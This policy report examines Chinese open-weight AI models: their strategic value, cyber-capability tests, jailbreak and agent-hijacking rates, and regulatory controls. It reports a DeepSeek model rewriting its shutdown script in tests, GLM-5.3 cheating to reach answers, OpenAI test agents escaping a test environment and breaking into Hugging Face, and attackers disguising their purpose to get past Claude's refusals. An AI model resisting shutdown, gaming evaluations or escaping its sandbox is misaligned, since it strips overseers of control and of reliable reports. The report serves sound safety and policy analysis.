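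Widely used models can also shape technical standards. Luong argues that if developers around the world build on Qwen, Chinese companies will influence the architecture and data formats that other products have to work with. The October draft supports this ambition by offering automatic licences to companies that take part in setting international standards. It also promises more help with technology exports among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, an international body that China proposed in 2025. But other countries can use a format without following China's lead on anything else, and Chinese companies earn no royalties from a standard that everyone can copy.

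Open weights also let Chinese models run on foreign companies' chips, as Kimi K3 does. The Chinese state doesn't own those chips and can't train models on them, so this extends the reach of Chinese AI more than it adds to China's own computing capacity.

### What the state gives up

The most obvious cost is financial, since developers that earn less from their models pay less tax and have less to spend on the next one. If private investors withdraw, the government may have to choose between funding the developers itself and letting them stop releasing their model weights.

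Open weights also help rivals, since foreign companies and factories can use them. Luong attributes Meta's retreat from open models partly to concern that Chinese laboratories had used Llama to improve their own. China would face the same problem if it overtook the United States.

Domestic security is the risk most likely to change policy. Foreigners or criminals inside China could use a published model to attack Chinese computers. Webster thinks this could eventually lead the government to restrict open models, but that political dissent probably won't. The authorities already check identities online and monitor the platforms dissidents would need to organize. Large models also need expensive hardware, and their developers train some political restrictions into them.

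Before the October draft, in September 2025, the Cyberspace Administration, China's main internet and AI regulator, had published a framework for technical standards that emphasized the risks of open-source models. Stanford HAI warned in December 2025 that a serious accident or security threat could lead the government to restrict releases quickly. It compared this possibility to the campaign against Chinese technology platforms that began in late 2020, when the state tightened control over companies it had encouraged to grow.

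### If the most advanced AI decides national power

How Beijing weighs these benefits and risks depends on how much it thinks the best models matter. If AI is mainly a tool for raising productivity, China can do well with models that are a few months old, provided its companies use them widely. Publishing the models helps companies adopt them and gives up little. But if the country with the strongest model could win wars or automate research before anyone else, giving rivals a comparable model might be reckless.

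A simple invented calculation shows how this works. Let the value of a release to the state be

B − C + w × h

where B is the benefit from users, standards and use at home, and C is the lost income and the risk of misuse. The release also changes China's position relative to the leader by h, and w is how important the government thinks that position is. Let B be 10 and C be 6. While China trails, a release might improve its position by 2, because the leaders lose some revenue and learn little from a weaker model. Once China is level, the same act might worsen its position by 5, because rivals receive something as good as their own best work.

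| | China trails (h = 2) | China is level (h = −5) |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing doubts that the frontier decides power (w = 0.2) | 4.4 | 3 |
| Beijing believes that it does (w = 2) | 8 | −6 |

So a government that believes the frontier is decisive might favor releases more than a doubter does while it is behind, then stop them when it catches up. Support for open models today therefore doesn't show that Beijing is relaxed about the frontier. The result also depends on releases hurting the leaders. If releases reduce Chinese developers' training budgets more than American developers', h could be negative even for a country that trails. If h were −3, the believer's value would be −2, and it would keep the models closed from the start.

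There is evidence for both beliefs. AI Plus and the draft Five-Year Plan focus on practical use, and several leading Chinese scientists doubt that ever-larger language models are the best route to general intelligence. Chinese cloud companies also spent much less than American ones in 2025. Bloomberg Intelligence estimated that the Chinese companies spent less than $40 billion and the American ones at least $350 billion, although Bank of America's estimate for China was $98 billion. But a country that can't buy enough advanced chips might spend less even if it wanted to lead.

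Reuters reports that Anthropic's Mythos worried Beijing because such a model might be used in cyberattacks, and that Chinese companies set out to build their own versions. The draft list also singles out the world's ten most capable models, which suggests that officials think frontier capability matters. However, they may see it as a serious security risk without believing that it decides which country is strongest.

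## What safety tests show about losing control of the weights

Once a model's weights are public, neither its developer nor a government can supervise everyone who runs it. Tests by governments and companies show that by autumn 2026 the best Chinese open-weight model could carry out some complex cyberattacks on simulated networks. There is much less evidence about what people have done with such models.

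### What a developer can no longer do

The provider of a closed model has five kinds of control:

- It can refuse a customer, or close the account of one who breaks its rules.
- It can monitor use and look for suspicious patterns across many requests.
- It can limit access. When the American government let Anthropic bring back its Mythos 5 model in June 2026, only about 100 vetted American organizations got it, according to SecureWorld's *Alert*.
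- It can correct the model for everyone at once by changing the version on its servers.
- It can withdraw the model, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that publishing a model's weights permanently ends these options. A developer can use them until then. Zhipu held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks in August while it tested the model and gave selected security partners access, Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Once Zhipu released the weights, access was no longer limited to those partners.

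eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* points out that an organization that runs the model itself has to set up its own access controls, logging and monitoring. A hospital would probably set these up, but a criminal has no reason to.

### Which protections travel with a download

According to Baptista and Chen, Zhipu trained GLM-5.3 to reject malicious tasks and added systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. Only the training carries over when someone downloads the model, and further training can undo it.

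Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organization, tested whether a DeepSeek model would try to rewrite the script meant to shut it down. The model did so in 40 percent of cases without the provider's filters and 12 percent with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). Those filters run on the provider's server, so someone who downloads the weights gets the model without them.

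Closed models' safeguards fail too. AISI's testers found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to answer requests it would normally refuse, that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied for testing GPT-5.5. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking the final version. OpenAI could at least try to repair the model for all its users. If testers find the same kind of weakness in GLM-5.3, Zhipu can publish a better version, but nobody has to switch to it.

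### American tests of Chinese models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the US Department of Commerce, has tested Chinese open-weight models since 2025. Its first evaluation compared three DeepSeek models with GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the gap between the American and DeepSeek models was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the best American model solved over 20 percent more tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

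The difference in safeguards was much larger. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. In tests of agent hijacking, it was also 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow instructions that an attacker had hidden in material the agent read. In simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and passed on users' passwords.

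Two months later, CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was only modestly better than DeepSeek's V3.1. It reported that both models scored 40 percent on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, while GPT-5 scored 73.5 percent.

By July 2026 the results were more mixed. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released in June. It was close to the leaders in answering science questions but far behind them in writing exploits, programs that use a software flaw to break into a system.

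| Test, score in percent | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploits for flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine (ExploitBench) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| Difficult hacking puzzles (CTF-Archive) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

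GLM-5.2 resisted attacks better than earlier Chinese models. None of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on it, although attacks tailored to the model succeeded sooner than they did against the American closed models. It also refused most of 30 requests that stated a malicious purpose, even with a public jailbreak. But when CAISI gave it ten exploit-writing tasks that didn't state a malicious purpose, it never refused. Its refusals seem to depend on how a request is worded, so they offer weak protection against anyone who doesn't reveal their purpose.

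In biology, GLM-5.2 answered fewer sensitive questions than other Chinese models but many more than the American ones. The test measured whether the model complied and how much detail it gave, but not whether the answers were correct, so we can't tell how useful they would be to someone trying to cause harm.

Kimi K3 was stronger at cyberattacks than GLM-5.2. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, it scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, while GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent, slightly higher than in the earlier report. Kimi K3 did not reach the most serious outcome, running any code the attacker chooses, on any of the 41 tasks. The most capable closed models reached it on 20 of them on average.

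The testers also used a simulated company network called The Last Ones, which has about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours to break through. The attack has 32 steps. On average, Kimi K3 got to step 17, GLM-5.2 to step 11, and the best American models to between steps 28 and 29. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards never stopped it from trying. But the network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had planted a route through it.

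### How far to trust the tests

CAISI runs its tests for a government that wants American AI to win. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, presented the first evaluation as proof that "American AI dominates". A presidential plan also directs the centre to look for security vulnerabilities and foreign influence in rivals' models.

DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro about two months behind the leaders, while CAISI's put it about eight months behind, using different benchmarks. CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results. It included some tests that aren't public, so DeepSeek couldn't have trained on them, but outsiders can't check them. CAISI also reproduced DeepSeek's reported GPQA score to make sure it was running the model properly.

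Several findings are inconvenient for the American side. In the 2025 evaluation, one American model did similar work for 35 percent less than DeepSeek, but in 2026 the centre reported that V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks. British tests of GLM-5.2 also agree fairly well with the American ones, which makes deliberate bias in the capability scores less likely, although the two institutes work together.

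In the safeguard comparison, CAISI tested the American models with their server-side filters on, as the public gets them, and ran the Chinese models on its own machines without any filters. That is the right comparison for someone who downloads the weights, but it may overstate the risk from customers of Zhipu's own API, which CAISI did not test.

Chinese institutions run similar tests. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, assesses five kinds of risk, including cyberattacks and persuasion. DeepSeek's release policy takes its red lines from a related framework, so concern about these capabilities isn't only an American argument against a competitor.

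Some Chinese commentators do see it that way. Huxiu carried a translation of a report on the security risks of Chinese AI by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The Chinese editors introduced it as a product of confrontational thinking that would support lobbying to suppress China. According to Baptista and Chen, Zhipu argued that advanced defensive tools should be available to makers of open-source software and small security teams, not just to the customers of a few closed developers.

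### Political content

A model's political slant is in its weights, so it remains when a customer runs the model privately. In the 2025 evaluation, DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models.

CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking's answers agreed with about 26 percent of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in the test when the questions were in Chinese, 7 percent when they were in English, and a minimal share when they were in Spanish or Arabic. A Kenyan company that uses the model in English would therefore see much less of this slant than a user in Singapore who writes in Chinese. The two evaluations used different question sets, so their scores don't show whether Chinese models are becoming more or less political.

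These tests measure what the models answer, not whether those answers change anyone's mind. Most business tasks, such as summarising a contract, don't involve the subject. Users can also alter the slant by retraining a model. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity published R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek R1 that it had retrained to answer questions the original avoided.

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that Chinese models may also differ in behaviour and security in ways ordinary evaluations don't detect. For instance, a model might write less secure code only in rare circumstances. Good results on standard tests can't rule this out, but the possibility isn't evidence that a particular model has a hidden fault.

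### Testing what a hostile user could make

The government tests were run on models with their trained refusals intact. A capable attacker could train a model further to remove its refusals and improve its skills, so these tests give a lower bound on what someone could do with the weights.

OpenAI tried to measure the worst-case risks of gpt-oss before releasing it in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cyberattacks. They used tasks related to creating biological threats, for which the model could browse the web, and hacking puzzles. They then compared the result with other models, including OpenAI's closed model o3.

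The retrained gpt-oss was still weaker than o3 in both fields, and o3 was below OpenAI's threshold for high risk. Compared with existing open-weight models, gpt-oss might have slightly increased biological capability, but it did not advance the frontier much. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish.

The approach suits a release that cannot be undone, but the finding has limits. OpenAI was judging its own product, and test scores cannot measure whether a person could do the work in a laboratory. The published weights also remain available to attackers, who may find better training methods later. The result does not apply to other models or later years, because o3 was soon far behind the frontier.

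GLM-5.3 shows how much further training can add. Zhipu's model card, *GLM-5.3*, reports that the model uses the same base as GLM-5.2 but more than doubles GLM-5.2's scores on tests of exploitation. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that Japan's AI Safety Institute also found GLM-5.3 more than twice as capable as the earlier model at developing attack code. A test of GLM-5.2 as published would have missed this potential. Zhipu has far more chips and expertise than most criminals, but a hostile state might have enough of both.

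DeepSeek's December policy requires it to test models without server-side filters before publishing their weights. According to ChinaTechNews, the tests cover cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, manipulation, and loss of control. DeepSeek judges each area separately because a model with ordinary average scores could still be the most dangerous in one area. Testing without external filters measures the model as people first download it. This is a weaker test than OpenAI's, which also included hostile training. DeepSeek hasn't promised to publish its full analyses.

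### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Another approach is to keep the model from ever learning the dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data filtered to remove text that could help someone create a biological threat. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing used for training.

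The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the material that had been left out. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. Earlier methods, which try to suppress knowledge after a model has learned it, failed after less than a tenth as much training. The filtering did not measurably harm unrelated abilities.

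This protection is in the weights, so it survives a download. It doesn't stop a model from using dangerous information that a user puts in the prompt or that a search tool finds. The models were also tiny compared with Kimi K3, so the experiment could not test whether a much larger model could work out missing facts from the rest of its training.

Filtering also seems a poor fit for preventing cyberattacks. A biology filter can remove specialized documents that most users will never need, but the ability to read a large program and find its mistakes is useful to both programmers and attackers. Zhipu reports that GLM-5.3's cyber ability "developed faster than we expected" as the company expanded later training, although it had also trained the model on security tasks. According to Digital Watch, AISI similarly thinks such skills may come with general progress in coding and reasoning.

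### How many months behind

Like Raschka, the government testers measure the lag by finding an earlier closed model with a similar score. CAISI combines scores from different benchmarks with a method from school testing. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance of success is

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

In CAISI's May results, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 points and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, on a scale where every 400 additional points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time. V4 Pro scored about the same as GPT-5, which had come out about eight months earlier.

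| Open model | Who compared it | Skills | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | Overall | about 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | Overall | about 2 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI | Short cyber tasks | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Overall | about 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Cyber | about 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Long simulated attacks | just under 7 months |
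| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Raschka | Overall | 64 days |

The CNAS report estimates a lag of 3 to 12 months. The estimates differ partly because the testers examined different skills and models, so the drop from eight months to 64 days doesn't measure a trend. AISI's results are easier to compare over time because it tested cyber skills throughout. Open models trailed by 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 and by 4 to 7 months in mid-2026. AISI treats the seven-month figure as weaker evidence than the four-month one because it comes from long simulated attacks, of which there are fewer.

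No comparable estimate seems to exist for biological tasks. The gpt-oss study gives a rough lower limit for one model, because the model was still behind o3, released less than four months earlier, even after hostile training. DeepSeek R1 scored 38.6 percent on a virology test, above the human average of 22.6 percent, according to Huxiu's account of the CNAS report. So an open model from early 2025 had considerable knowledge of virology, but answering questions isn't the same as working safely and successfully with a virus.

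### Why the lag matters to defenders

If the owners of important software can use the strongest closed model first, they can look for their own flaws before attackers get an equally capable open model. Whether they can fix those flaws in time depends as much on how long repairs take as on how far open models lag behind. Suppose a bank needs six months to find and repair the flaws that a new model can exploit. If open models are eight months behind, the bank finishes with two months to spare. If they are four months behind, anyone with enough computing power has two months to look for flaws that the bank hasn't yet repaired.

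Anthropic used this reasoning for Mythos Preview, which it announced in April 2026 and offered only to selected defenders. Those defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities, according to Anthropic's report *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). AISI's estimated lag of four to seven months implied that comparable open models would arrive between August and November. Zhipu launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August, and by late September Fasano and colleagues had concluded that models like Mythos Preview "have now arrived".

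Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests, while the same attacks failed against Claude with its safeguards on. Anthropic sells Claude and has an interest in showing that restricted access works better. But CAISI also judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model, and the security company Irregular reached a similar view.

Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and it completed three of them at least once. AsiaOne reported in *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) that this was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, though GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models. GLM-5.3 also repeatedly ignored instructions. Pogorelec (2026) notes in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that this happened in separate evaluations,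 so it doesn't by itself cast doubt on the three completed attacks. Some of the skills that made Mythos Preview alarming therefore seem to have arrived in an open model, but the tests don't show that GLM-5.3 is equal to Mythos Preview overall.

### Misuse so far

Most public warnings about these models are forecasts. In June, security researchers worried that GLM-5.2 would make hacking cheaper, as Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported. In August, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, predicted that open models with hacking skills would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", according to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

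The same article suggests that people may be more alarmed than the threat warrants, because Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice in the July tests. But those tests came before GLM-5.3, which is much better at writing exploits than its predecessor.

At least one documented real-world attack has used an open-weight model. In July 2025 CERT-UA, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, described malware called LAMEHUG that used Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder to write commands for infected computers. The malware reached the model through Hugging Face's API, so a provider could still have cut off its access. The model's contribution looks small, because an ordinary programmer could have written such commands in advance.

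Better-known cases involve closed models. In 2025 Anthropic described an espionage campaign in which human operators chose the targets and used Claude Code to carry out much of the attack. The operators got around Claude's training by hiding the purpose of the work. According to the DeepLearning.AI article, OpenAI's test agents escaped a test environment in 2026 and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

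These cases don't show that closed models are more dangerous. Anthropic could discover the espionage because the requests passed through its servers. If the same group had run GLM-5.3 on its own machines, investigators might have found the break-in without learning which model was involved. So a short list of known cases is weak evidence that people rarely misuse open weights.

### What an open model adds

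The harm from a release depends on what attackers could already do. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) points out that researchers without advanced models can find many of the flaws those models find. Attackers can also trick closed models or use older open ones. Under its policy, DeepSeek therefore compares new models with existing open ones. A model that offers nothing beyond what people can already download probably adds little risk, but the first to cross a dangerous threshold can add a lot. Later developers can then point to that model when they publish their own.

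An open model helps a skilled state group less than it helps a criminal who lacks expertise or keeps losing accounts. It can also make repeated attempts much cheaper. AISI estimated that, at the developers' list prices, one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. One attempt with Claude cost as much as about 71 with V4-Pro, although V4-Pro didn't get as far.

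Repetition can make an unreliable model useful. Kimi K3 completed the simulated company attack once in ten attempts. If that were its true success rate and the attempts were independent, 20 attempts would give an 88 percent chance of at least one success. On a real network, though, the first few failures might alert defenders, which the simulation lacked.

The same weights also help defenders. Hugging Face's staff, for example, used GLM-5.2 to analyse an attack. Neither attack scores nor counts of discovered flaws show which side gains more. An uplift study tests this more directly by comparing what people achieve with a model to what similar people achieve with their existing tools. NIST is taking comments on draft guidance for evaluating uplift until 22 February 2027, almost six months after Zhipu published GLM-5.3's weights.

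## What governments and companies can still control

Nobody can take back published weights, but companies and governments can still influence whether a developer publishes a model, how easily people can run it and which organizations may use it.

| Point of control | Who holds it | What it reaches | What escapes once copies exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | The developer and its home government | The decision to publish | Any danger the testers missed |
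| Delayed or partial release | The developer, or a government that requires it | The timing, and any parts held back | Everything in the published files |
| Licence | The developer, through the courts | Companies with a name and assets | Anonymous users |
| Model repository | Hugging Face, ModelScope and similar sites | The usual download route | Copies on other sites and private disks |
| Hosting provider | Cloud companies and their governments | People who can't run a large model themselves | Small models, foreign hosts, private machines |
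| Large computing clusters | Chip sellers, data centres and governments | Mainly the training of later models | Models that already exist |
| Rules for users | Governments and employers | Organizations that obey the law | Criminals and users abroad |

### Tests and delays before release

Testing prevents harm only if somebody can stop the release when the results are bad. In the United States, testing is voluntary for developers. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a framework for national security assessments but ruled out mandatory licensing before deployment. In September, lawmakers introduced the American AI Security Act, which would add mandatory requirements. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that Chinese models should meet the same standards as American ones, but *OpenAI and Anthropic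 unite against open models* (Axios, 2026) notes that there were no detailed safety standards for American models yet.

American officials have had more influence over closed models than a voluntary framework suggests. According to Mills, the June order against Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models was the first US use of export controls directly on model weights. ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), citing CNBC, reports that officials had begun deciding which companies could use the newest models and had asked OpenAI to limit access to GPT-5.6. A White House official denied that the government approves releases. OpenAI could comply because it held the only copies and could admit customers in stages. Moonshot had the same control over Kimi K3 until 27 July, but American officials have no authority over the company.

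Beijing can require Chinese developers to test their models, and its draft export rules would require them to report open releases of strong models. On the Trivium China Podcast in July, Kendra Schaefer, the firm's head of technology policy research, guessed that China might go further and require a security assessment before a developer publishes a model's weights. Under such a rule, the developer could still offer the model online at once, and could withdraw it if users found a serious fault before the weights were published.

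Moonshot and Zhipu have each published a model's weights within about two weeks of announcing it. That is short compared with the time defenders need. In the earlier example, a bank needed six months to repair its flaws but had only four before an equally capable open model appeared. A two-week delay would close about a quarter of that two-month gap, and only if the bank could use the hosted model to look for flaws during the delay.

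Developers can also hold back part of a model. Alibaba left image input out of the downloadable Qwen3.8-Max, which protects its paid service more than the public, since a text-only model can still write attack code. Modular training, which Anthropic and the research company AE Studio have studied, might allow a more useful kind of partial release. If developers could confine dangerous knowledge to a separate part of a model, they could publish the rest.

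### Licences and download sites

A licence works against companies that a developer can find and sue, though the MIT licence has few terms to enforce. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires users to obey the law, but that is unlikely to deter people planning a cyberattack. A government can't enforce the licence on Moonshot's behalf.

Hugging Face could delete a model's page or require downloaders to identify themselves. Either step would deter casual users and stop programs that fetch the model automatically. But the site would have to act within hours to keep copies from spreading, because Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes take about three and a half hours to download over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. Anyone who has finished can upload the files elsewhere, including to China's ModelScope, which American law doesn't govern.

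### Who can run Kimi K3

Running Kimi K3 is much harder than copying it. The weights alone fill the memory of twenty H100 chips. These chips usually come in servers of eight, so a user needs three servers, or 24 chips. At the $2.50 per chip-hour used in the earlier example, the three servers cost $60 an hour, or about $526,000 a year if they run continuously. A large bank could afford this, but most companies and nearly all individuals would pay a hosting provider instead.

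Companies that host Kimi K3 have much of the control over it that OpenAI has over its own models, including the ability to screen requests and close accounts. A government can also supervise a few dozen companies more easily than everyone who might download the model.

This control has a gap, because an attacker doesn't need the model for a year, and renting 24 chips for a weekend costs $2,880. If a government required only sellers of model access to screen their users, an attacker could avoid screening by renting bare chips and loading the weights privately. Requiring chip-rental companies to identify their customers would make this harder, though the companies still wouldn't normally see the prompts.

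Users can also get around the controls through providers abroad. The day after Kimi K3's weights came out, Feng (2026) reported in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* that Alibaba's cloud unit had made servers with its own chips compatible with the model. A platform using Huawei's chips could run it too. An American order to hosting providers, or even to Nvidia, wouldn't reach those services. It also wouldn't reach smaller models, which don't need a hosting provider.

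### Chips and answers for the next model

Training a frontier model takes far more chips than running one. Governments can therefore slow the next model by restricting access to large computing clusters, though they can do little about copies of models already released. On 15 November the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a rule meant to stop companies from avoiding chip controls by renting American chips in third countries. According to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026), the rule restricts chip sales to third-party data centres in countries under American arms embargoes and requires licences for five more countries.

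The leaders also control the answers that followers use for distillation. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes measures that Anthropic reported in October. Users can no longer edit a conversation's history, which had helped them extract the model's reasoning. A two-stage system looks for accounts that collect answers in bulk, and Anthropic cuts their quotas or bans them. The company said this had reduced the number of reasoning tokens others could extract by 90 to 99 percent. It put the false alarm rate below 0.1 percent, which could still mean up to 1,000 false alarms per million legitimate cases. Anthropic also warned that distillers would move to less protected services unless other American companies took the same measures.

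The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes these two kinds of pressure as a sudden threat to Chinese developers. It is too early to see the effect in their releases, because the chip rule was less than three weeks old when MiniMax launched M4. Tighter chip controls may delay the next Chinese model but make its developer more likely to publish the weights, since laboratories short of chips have more reason to do so.

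### Bans on DeepSeek and what they miss

In February 2025 Australia's Department of Home Affairs ordered government bodies to remove DeepSeek's products, apps and web services from their systems and devices. The Czech government banned DeepSeek's products from state administration that July. Both governments worried that the Chinese state could get official data.

That worry applies to DeepSeek's own app and API, but much less to its weights when they run on someone else's server in Prague or Virginia, because users' questions never reach DeepSeek. A rule that names a foreign provider's service therefore doesn't cover the same model running on a domestic machine. That exemption may be sensible if the only aim is to protect data, but the model's political slant and any hidden faults remain wherever it runs.

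The American defence act for 2026 avoids this gap by restricting models according to who developed them, not who runs them. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, a copy of the enacted text, gives the Secretary of Defense 30 days to require the removal of AI developed by DeepSeek, its parent High Flyer, or companies High Flyer supports. Contractors can't use this AI for defence contracts, although the Secretary can grant waivers for purposes such as research and testing.

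The enacted text bans AI from DeepSeek but requires the Secretary only to consider guidance against other Chinese developers. Contractors must follow any such guidance. *AI Supply Chain and Security*, a summary by the law firm Freshfields, describes the ban more broadly than the text does, as also covering AI from any company based in China. Freshfields also points out that the ban on "successor" AI from DeepSeek could be hard to interpret.

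The Senate's defence bill for 2027 goes much further. Zhou reports that Section 1651 names ten Chinese developers, including Moonshot, Alibaba and Zhipu. The section also covers models "substantially derived" from theirs through fine-tuning, distillation, compression or merging.

| What a Pentagon office uses | A rule against DeepSeek's own service | Section 1532, in force | Section 1651, proposed |
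|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's app | Bars it | Bars it | Bars it |
| DeepSeek's weights on an American server | Misses it | Bars it | Bars it |
| An American model fine-tuned from DeepSeek's weights | Misses it | Unclear | Bars it if substantially derived |
| Kimi K3 on an American server | Misses it | Allows it unless the Pentagon issues guidance | Bars it |

Section 1651 would probably rule out Harvey's Tenet and Cursor's Composer 2 for Pentagon work, since both companies started from Kimi weights. Enforcement would depend on knowing a model's origin, which wasn't obvious with Composer 2 and can be even harder to identify after distillation. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill by mid-October, but Section 1651 was not law at that point.

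Proposals for the rest of the federal government had made less progress. Representatives introduced the No Adversarial AI Act in June 2025. Under the bill, a federal council would list AI from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and agencies could use listed AI only for exceptions such as research and counterterrorism, according to Akin's *U.S. Lawmakers Introduce No Adversarial AI Act*. A year later, wtfvote.us' *No Adversarial AI Act* still listed referral to a House committee as the bill's latest action. Two members introduced a similar bill, the China FIREWALL Act, on 1 October 2026. Zhou notes that it would also stop agencies from buying software built on restricted models, so an American company could lose federal customers by building its product on one.

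### What Washington considered in 2026

None of these measures would stop an ordinary American business from using Kimi K3. The administration has discussed ways to discourage that too. In June, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported that a government panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist. The administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. By mid-October, it had still not listed any Chinese open-weight developer over distillation, according to Zhou.

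The Entity List mainly restricts what others can supply to a listed company, though ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) describes a listing as effectively blocking American access to the company's technology. The Commerce Department added Zhipu to the list in January 2025, and Hugging Face's staff could still use Zhipu's GLM-5.2 in 2026. Listing Moonshot might make cloud companies nervous about signing a revenue-sharing deal with it, but wouldn't remove weights they already had.

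Senator Tom Cotton wrote to the Commerce Secretary that Chinese weights might contain backdoors and that audits offered only limited assurance. Semafor reports that he wanted to ban government agencies and contractors from using Chinese models. According to Slashdot, Kyle Chan of Brookings told CNBC that such procurement bans were possible but that banning the open models themselves was ultimately impossible. In November the Treasury and the White House science office were discussing whether to make companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash disclose their use of Chinese AI, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. With disclosure, officials and customers could at least see how widely the models are used, which they can't learn from download counts.

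Giving companies an alternative is another way to reduce the use of Chinese weights. House committees are examining whether American companies have to choose between expensive or restricted American models and cheap Chinese ones. In October Reflection AI, in which Nvidia has invested about $800 million, released its first open-weight model, Beam. It has 501 billion parameters, less than a fifth as many as Kimi K3, so more organizations could run it themselves.

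### The July letter and Anthropic's reply

On 24 July 2026, during this debate, American technology companies published an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. It does not mention China or Kimi K3. The signatories argue that open weights let start-ups, universities and hospitals use advanced AI without paying frontier prices for every task, and let customers keep control of their data and avoid being tied to one supplier. They ask the government to widen access to computing, fund shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions". On distillation, they want the law to target unlawful extraction from closed models, not the technique in general.

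Supporters of open-weight models concede that a developer loses control of released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They respond that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that closed models can also fail or be hacked. If society relies on a few closed models, each becomes a single point of failure.

The letter had 235 signatories by 2 August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). They include Nvidia, Amazon, Google, Meta and Hugging Face, hosting providers such as Together AI and Fireworks, and companies that have tried Chinese models, such as Coinbase and DoorDash. Many sell the chips or servers needed to run a cheap model, and others save money by using one. Harry Godfrey, whose Little Tech Association represents nearly 200 start-ups, called a ban "an existential threat to hundreds of companies" in an interview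 reported by ChinaTechNews in *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026).

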